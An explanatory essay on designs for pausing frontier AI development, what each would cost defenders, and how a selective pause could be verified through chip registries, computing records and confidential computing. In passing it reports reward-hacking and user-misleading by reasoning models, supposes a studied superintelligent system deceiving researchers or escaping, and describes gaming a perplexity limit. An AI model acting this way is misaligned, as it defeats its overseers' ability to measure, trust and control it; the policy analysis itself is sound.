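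A limit on ability would keep its meaning as training became more efficient, unlike a threshold based on computing power. It would require a way to measure ability, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

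Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more *reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks, and can make it much better at mathematics or programming without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

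A developer could easily game the measure. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 80 per cent, for a perplexity of 1.25. The developer could flatten the probabilities so that the correct word gets only 50 per cent. Perplexity would rise to 2, making the model look much weaker, even though the correct word would still be its first choice.

A perplexity limit could also make models less safe, because a laboratory that had reached it would have a strong incentive to do more reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues note that reasoning models, which developers train heavily in this way, are especially prone to exploiting unintended solutions and misleading their users.

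A perplexity limit would spare almost all AI work in biology, because models of proteins and DNA predict sequences of molecules, not human text. This would help people designing toxins as much as people designing vaccines.

Bostrom thinks that letting developers proceed once they meet a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely. Laboratories that agreed on the limits might still disagree about which safeguards were adequate, particularly if only one of them was ready to release a product.

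### What defenders would lose

A limit on general capability would affect the various kinds of defence very differently.

*Specialised biology models* would lose least from a pause. One of the largest is Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which implies that training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a quarter of the American bill's threshold but more than twice the level at which MIRI would ban training. Under the treaty, the next such model would need special authorisation. This could hinder the screening of DNA orders, where the main unsolved problem is predicting what an unfamiliar protein does. But the authorities would have some reason to hesitate, since a model that can recognise a new toxin might also help to design one.

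*Flaw-finding systems* depend much more on general progress, because finding flaws in programs takes the same skills as writing programs. If only American companies paused, their best models would stop improving while Chinese developers continued. Open-weight models follow the best models closely, so the defenders' lead could disappear within about half a year. Attackers might then be able to download something better than the defenders' best American tools. Scher and colleagues similarly think that, for AI in general, an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

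If every country paused, attackers' tools would stop improving too. Defenders could use the time to repair old systems, and better defensive tools matter less when owners are slow to install the repairs. Who joins a pause therefore matters more for cyber defence than what it exempts. An American pause with a generous exemption for security research could leave hospitals worse off than a worldwide pause with no exemption.

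An exemption could still help if it limited who could use the model. A government might let a company train a stronger flaw-finding model on the condition that it keeps the weights private and offers the model first to the people who maintain widely used software. Attackers would then have to steal it. But the company would also own a more capable general model, which the pause was meant to prevent.

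*Safety research* that needs only existing models, such as studying how a model works or building a monitor to catch its mistakes, could continue under every one of these designs. But some faults may appear only in models more capable than today's. Researchers cannot test a fix for a fault that no existing model has, so a halt on new models would leave them with theory and imperfect substitutes.

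Defenders could also do more with the models they already have. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people should deliberately speed up the development of AI tools that help people judge what is true, help rivals reach agreements, or address particular dangers, such as better screening for pathogens. When AI is advancing quickly, having such a tool even a few months earlier could make a difference.

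Much of this work requires no new frontier model. It involves collecting the right data, adapting an existing model, testing it and persuading busy officials to use it. A pause could even help, because engineers who stop training new models could build applications instead. But companies would prefer applications that sell, and few customers would pay for a tool to help two governments negotiate, so governments or charities would have to fund many of the protective applications.

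The argument has limits. The quality of a forecasting tool is limited by the model behind it, so a pause would cap how good the tool could get. A tool that helps a government plan and persuade may also help it deceive. And a developer could call almost any product a safety tool, the same problem officials would face in sorting research.

### How pauses go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some are political. People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a useful one later. Poorly written rules might produce paperwork instead of safety, a recession might make countries more hostile to each other, or the enforcement system might remain after it was no longer needed and make governments more oppressive. Three of the fourteen bear directly on defence.

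A pause could *prolong exposure to existing AI*. Models already in circulation would remain dangerous, and more advanced AI that might have helped contain them would not arrive. This problem is most serious where defence needs better AI, as it often does for finding software flaws, and least serious where defence needs only more money and effort.

An exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian companies to the armed forces. Bostrom thinks this might mean more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight, less competent safety work and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power. His view gets some support from the fact that American officials interpreted the exemption for biological defence in secret after 1969.

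Yet a government has good reason to want such an exemption, because it has networks to protect. One compromise would let the armed forces use and adapt existing models but not train larger ones. An international agreement would make this easier to accept. Bostrom notes that an agreement banning all new frontier systems, with effective checks, might avoid some of the risk of militarisation, because each country would know that its rival's armed forces were under the same ban.

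*Continued progress in hardware and algorithms* could make the end of a pause more dangerous than its beginning. Suppose that better algorithms double the efficiency of training every year and that chips of a given price double in computing power every two years. After a four-year pause, the same budget would buy 64 times (16 × 4) as much effective computing power. That increase would all become available on the day the pause ended, instead of in yearly steps of about 2.8 times that people could have learned from. Bostrom calls this stored-up progress an *overhang*.

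The calculation is probably an overestimate. Companies buy chips largely to train and run better models, so a long pause would reduce demand for chips and slow their improvement. Governments could also end a pause gradually, for example by tripling the limit on training each year. But that would require keeping the rules in force when people most want to drop them.

Bostrom also describes an extreme version, in which the pause holds until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern it. MIRI's thresholds show how this might begin. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100 chips would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster is no great threat at present. But if efficiency doubled every year, then in less than seven years a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²².

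MIRI answers that the treaty would restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods, and that the technical body could lower the thresholds. Both measures would slow the growth of the overhang, but they would also hinder defenders. Lower thresholds would catch more biology models and university experiments, and the research restrictions could cover some research into how models work, because it could also make training more efficient. The longer such a pause lasts, the more defensive work it is likely to restrict.

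The sponsors' summary of the American bill does not mention chips or algorithms. A developer could spend the pause learning how to do more with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which the threshold allows. The data-centre bill would restrict hardware in the United States but not algorithms.

### A short pause, taken late

Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AI that could match people at everything, then pausing briefly before releasing it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This preference follows partly from his timing model, which counts only people now alive, but the case for pausing late doesn't depend entirely on that restriction.

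Safety researchers have to guess how such a system will work until it exists. They can then study it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their research. Bostrom expects the greatest progress in the first weeks or months, good progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. A month's pause would therefore improve safety more soon after the system is built than earlier or later. Waiting until then would also give defenders more time to improve their own tools before the pause.

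He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead, stopping to take precautions until a competitor catches up. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself. But he thinks the present leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

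A pause with no natural end could become permanent even if nobody intended it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer a few more years of safety research, and by the time they were old, others would have taken their place.

Scher and colleagues think that a late pause may come too late. They want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, because after that it might take only months or a few years to produce AI far beyond human ability. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so developers who plan to stop just short of one can't be sure when to stop. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest safety problems to appear only at levels of ability where humanity could not recover from a mistake. On this view, the system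 that Bostrom wants to study could deceive the people studying it or escape.

Testing may not show in time how dangerous a system is. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. If systems don't improve between tests, one with an 80 per cent risk would pass three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, so testing would almost always expose it. But a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass all three 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk would do so 51 per cent of the time. A government would therefore learn little from three passes about whether a system's risk was 10 or 20 per cent. Bostrom accepts that his tests are better at spotting terrible systems than at making this distinction.

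A late pause would also require restraint when it is most difficult, because a company with a finished system would have the most to gain from releasing it and its rivals would be close behind. An early halt, however, would have to last much longer, for decades by MIRI's own estimate. Throughout that time, existing models would keep spreading and efficiency gains would keep weakening the thresholds.

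When to pause depends largely on whether the last steps before superintelligence will be slow enough to notice. If they take years, researchers can learn from each new system, and pausing late makes good use of people's limited patience for a pause. If they take weeks, governments that wait may have no chance to pause. Governments could make the speed matter less by agreeing in advance how they would pause.

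### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the pace of AI research is the main thing to control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions, and they consider *societal resilience*, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

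A pause on advanced AI threatens resilience less than any other kind of defence. A hospital can keep paper copies of essential records, a water company can practise running its pumps by hand, and a city can improve the air in its schools, none of which requires a better AI model. A government that worked on resilience would also be less exposed if a pause failed or if nobody agreed to one.

Their argument implies, though they do not say so, that a pause of a year or two would do most defenders little harm. If organisations take years to make use of new tools, most defenders have not yet caught up with existing models, and better ones would have sat unused in many of the places that most need protection. The exceptions are specialists who already work at the limit of current tools, such as those who look for flaws in browsers and operating systems.

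The main objection is that resilience works best against disasters that people can recover from. It would help after a cyberattack and reduce deaths in a pandemic, but it would do much less against MIRI's main worry, an AI system that permanently takes control away from people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. Someone who does assume this will see resilience as a useful addition to a pause but a poor substitute for one.

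| Design | Defensive work it spares | Main loopholes | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Use of existing models, most specialised biology models and small-scale safety research; repairs to large models are uncertain | Developers abroad, and more efficient training below the threshold | Congress can repeal it. The pause has no fixed end date, and the ban on superintelligence is meant to be permanent |
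| Halt on new data centres | Almost all research, though defenders compete for limited computing power | Better algorithms, new chips in existing buildings and construction abroad | Yes. It ends when Congress passes a law to protect the public |
| MIRI's treaty | Existing models and narrow applications; larger biology and safety projects need approval | Secret projects, and small clusters that become more useful as efficiency improves | Yes, with difficulty. Members review it every three years and can leave after 12 months' notice |
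| OpenAI's limits on capability | Everything below the limit; models of DNA and proteins if the measure is perplexity | Gaming the measure, more reinforcement learning, and laboratories that do not join | Yes. The limit rises when a laboratory shows adequate safeguards |
| Bostrom's short, late pause | Everything until the pause, then safety research on the finished system | Competitors that continue, theft of the system, and a developer that decides not to stop | The pause ends easily, but a mistake with the finished system might be permanent |

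## How could a selective pause be verified?

Most of these designs let some AI work continue, so someone has to check that the permitted work is what its owners say it is. A total halt would be easier to check. If a treaty shut every large data centre, a satellite that detected heat from one would have found a breach. Under a selective pause, the same heat could come from a company answering customers' questions, a university training a model of proteins, or a laboratory secretly training a forbidden system. All three need the same kinds of chips and engineers, so inspectors have to examine the work itself. Biology has the same difficulty, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

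A selective pause also needs a rule that defines forbidden content. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might let a project proceed once an international body had approved a detailed argument that it was safe. But researchers understand AI safety too poorly for this, so the paper falls back on limits on training computation. Such a limit is much easier to check, but it applies equally to a large medical model and a large hacking model.

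According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), some past security agreements created bodies to monitor compliance, while others relied on voluntary compliance. The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons show that this choice depends heavily on what can be measured.

### Counting nuclear material

The rules on nuclear energy are already a form of selective restraint. Most countries may run reactors but may not build bombs, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, so inspectors can learn a lot about what the material is for by measuring it.

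*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains how the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material. Each facility gives the agency a list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and location of each item. Inspectors then calculate a balance. If a store starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 150, it should hold 450. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again.

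The balance is less conclusive at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a 1 per cent measuring error amounts to 80 kilograms. The agency therefore also uses cameras and checks a country's declarations against inspectors' findings and outside information, such as trade data, scientific papers and reports from other governments.

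Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. A public database of news, patents and chip shipments seemed highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies seemed moderately feasible. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest match to the plutonium list, scored low for feasibility because no international body has the power to demand one.

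### The biological inspections that never began

The Biological Weapons Convention now binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The convention's members tried to add one after the Soviet programme came to light. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by early 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to some of the declared sites, and could have investigated a suspected violation if a member asked.

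In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes could not make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined violator, since legitimate and illegitimate work can look the same, and that they would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. They also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment, which several developing countries wanted to loosen. The talks needed consensus, so the American refusal ended them. That December, the United States tried to abolish the negotiating group, and the treaty's review conference was suspended for a year.

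The first objection was sound but limited. A visit to a vaccine plant could show that its tanks matched its declaration, but not what the staff would grow in them the following month. Supporters replied that the protocol, though never meant to provide proof, would have made cheating riskier and given countries a regular way to raise suspicions. They also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the visits before objecting that they were too weak. The secrecy objection was partly self-interested, because the United States had secret defensive projects, including the CIA's copy of a Soviet bomblet, that would have been awkward to explain to inspectors.

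UN inspectors in Iraq showed in the 1990s that counting supplies can sometimes expose a biological weapons programme. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. Its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. But the inspectors had far wider powers than any treaty offers, and still needed four years. In a country with a large drug industry, 17 tonnes would attract much less attention.

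The convention's members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification as one of the group's seven topics. In August the delegates made progress on a system for reviewing new science but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, with five negotiating days left. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, the final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 to agree recommendations for a review conference in 2027. The delegates are discussing a path towards stronger verification, but inspections are still a long way off.

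### What inspectors could learn about a data centre

AI falls somewhere between the other two fields. Programs and data are as easy to copy as a genome, but training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce the task to four questions:

1. Did the data centre really do the work its owner declared?
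2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Did the data centre do any other large-scale work?
4. Does anyone have a large group of chips that they haven't declared?

A verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. For instance, a perfect record of every known data centre does not show whether others exist.

*Chip registries* help with the fourth question. Owners would report where their chips are, from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check random samples. This can establish roughly how much computing power a country has and who controls it, but not what the chips are doing.

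*Records of computing use* help with the third. Inspectors would estimate how much computation took place from a measurement such as electricity consumption, then compare the estimate with the declared work. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, which is the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. If measurements were accurate to within 10 per cent, they would reveal an undeclared job of that size. They would be too coarse to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, so rules have to allow for the precision of the instruments.

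*Checks on the work itself* address the first two questions. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run on chips they trust and see whether they get roughly the same result. They could then test the finished model or search its training data for forbidden material. A developer that had promised to leave viral proteins out of a biology model's training data could show that it had done so.

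Companies do not want to hand their models to foreign inspectors. The inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons can itself contain dangerous knowledge. *Confidential computing*, a security feature of some recent AI chips, offers a way to protect both. The two sides first agree on a program. The chip then runs it on data that neither side can see in full, and releases only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic examined one another's code and ran it on data that each kept private.

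*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together. Hardware in the ordinary data centre would calculate a short code from the data and programs used there, which would identify them without revealing them. When the owner later brought the material to the neutral centre, a matching code would show that it was the same material, and inspectors could run their tests there without either government seeing the other's secrets.

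*People* can help answer all four questions. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A large secret project would have to keep hundreds of employees quiet, so protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers could be valuable. These measures may become less valuable as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues designed all these methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, which limits their use for policing exemptions. A university safety experiment uses much less computing, as does running a downloaded model. MIRI's treaty would extend monitoring to many smaller clusters, but inspectors would then have to check a great many small projects.

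### How soon could the methods work?

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but gave no timetable and warned that nobody had yet built or tested many of the devices. By April 2026, Harack thought that confidential computing was probably good enough to start with.

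| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | That an insider has reported or revealed a breach | Could begin soon; nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Chip registry with inspections | Where chips are and who owns them | Relatively simple technically, but no international body can require it |
| Power meters and other external sensors | Whether declared work accounts for most of the computing | Perhaps several months to build, according to Harack and colleagues; Baker and colleagues see unsolved technical problems |
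| Confidential computing on existing chips | Whether a declared model or data set passes an agreed test | Probably adequate for commercial work, but not for state secrets |
| New security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip has done | Several years, and possibly the replacement of millions of chips |

The estimate of several months for external devices is more plausible for a first version than for worldwide use. The strictest checks might need a device for every chip, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Current trials are far smaller. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which re-runs computations on a single rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures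 and successes. Amodo builds this kind of hardware and would profit from demand for it, but published failures would be useful evidence regardless of who sells the equipment.

### Fifty false alarms

Even a good check can flag mostly innocent projects. Suppose a pause exempts 1,000 projects and 10 of them are secretly doing forbidden work. A check that catches 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 would raise 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real.

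The check is still very useful. If a full investigation takes an inspector 20 days, investigating all 1,000 projects would take 20,000 days. Following up the 59 alarms would take about 1,180 days, although about 1,000 of those would be spent on innocent projects. A budget of 180 days, enough for only the nine real cases, would run out long before inspectors had found them all.

A second check can help or hurt, depending on how inspectors combine it with the first. These figures apply if the two checks are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

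| Procedure | Misused projects flagged, out of 10 | Innocent projects flagged, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Two checks, and either can raise the alarm | 9.9 | 97 | 9% |
| Two checks, and both must raise the alarm | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

If the second check takes two days and inspectors use it only on projects that the first has flagged, the total falls from 1,180 days to about 330, but inspectors catch roughly one fewer misused project. That may be acceptable for small AI experiments, but not for work that could start a pandemic. In practice, the two checks would also make some of the same mistakes, because both could wrongly flag an unusual but innocent project.

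False alarms matter even more for trust. A government that accused a rival after every alarm from the single check would be wrong about 85 per cent of the time, and the rival might reasonably conclude that the inspections were a pretext. With a fresh check each year, an honest laboratory would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within five years. If an alarm automatically stopped work, many laboratories might avoid exempt research, as a cautious university might under the American rules on dangerous virus research.

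An alarm should therefore prompt questions before any penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific concern, then demand closer monitoring. Temporary shutdowns and partial penalties would follow only if doubts remained.

### Should verification come before the pause?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers signed a statement on slowing the automation of AI research. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). According to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, the signatories wanted governments to develop these tools before they were needed, and did not ask for an immediate pause.

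There is a good case for this order. A government that can't check its rival has to guess and may be wrong, as Soviet weapons scientists were when they assumed that the United States was still making germ weapons. If it holds back and its rival doesn't, it could fall behind. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. Inspectors also need practice. If they first used a new sensor during a crisis, nobody would know whether an alarm meant a secret project or a faulty sensor.

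The case against waiting is that the tools may come too late. Five years from the 2025 estimate is 2030, and it assumed a serious effort. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems they listed were getting little or no work in early 2025. A pause would give governments a reason to pay for that work, and could free engineers to do it.

Nuclear testing offers a precedent for doing both at once. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. Meanwhile an American research programme, Project Vela, paid for better seismology. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, after each country had measured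 an explosion at the other's test site. Amodo recommends Vela and those joint measurements as models.

The precedent also shows the drawback of starting with whatever is easiest to check, since weapons development continued underground for decades. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centres could similarly push work into smaller ones.

Verification can wait longer if a cheat would gain less in the meantime. A short, fixed suspension of large training runs, like the one Bostrom suggests, needs only crude checks, but a selective pause that lasts for years needs much finer ones. Governments could start with a broad halt on large training runs and add exemptions as inspectors became able to check them. This would delay some defensive work at first, so it makes sense only if better checks are likely soon. Research on verification would also need an exemption, and the researchers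 would need chips for testing. If a general slowdown stopped this research, governments would be unable to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

### Does enforcement require mass surveillance?

In his paper on the urn of inventions, Bostrom argued that if an individual could destroy a city with easily available materials, governments might have to watch everyone all the time to prevent it. He imagined people wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI searched the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He presented this as an extreme measure for an extreme case and did not claim that it would be desirable overall.

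Critics reply that a world government with such powers would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, and this one would have no rival to restrain it. To stay in power, it might crush dissent and block inventions that threatened its control, including protective ones. It would also have good reason to develop dangerous technology for its own use, starting with AI for mass surveillance. Bostrom offers no convincing way to keep it focused on preventing disasters, and governments with ample power often fail to solve much simpler problems.

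This is a strong objection to the imagined system, but it applies less to inspections of a few large facilities. A critic can reject universal surveillance and still accept closer monitoring of particular technologies, as with nuclear materials. A chip registry doesn't require cameras in people's homes, and a DNA supplier can screen orders without monitoring its customers' other activities. Baker and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also decline to recommend better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Harack's privacy-preserving checks would reduce the intrusion further, since a program, unlike a human inspector, can report one result and erase everything else it examined.

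These safeguards work best while the dangerous activity is large-scale. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors enforcing the same limit would have to search ordinary offices, and eventually homes. Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably can't prevent access to a given AI capability forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and use them for defence before they spread. On that view, governments should plan to drop a limit once enforcing it would mean searching homes, and have the defences in place by then.
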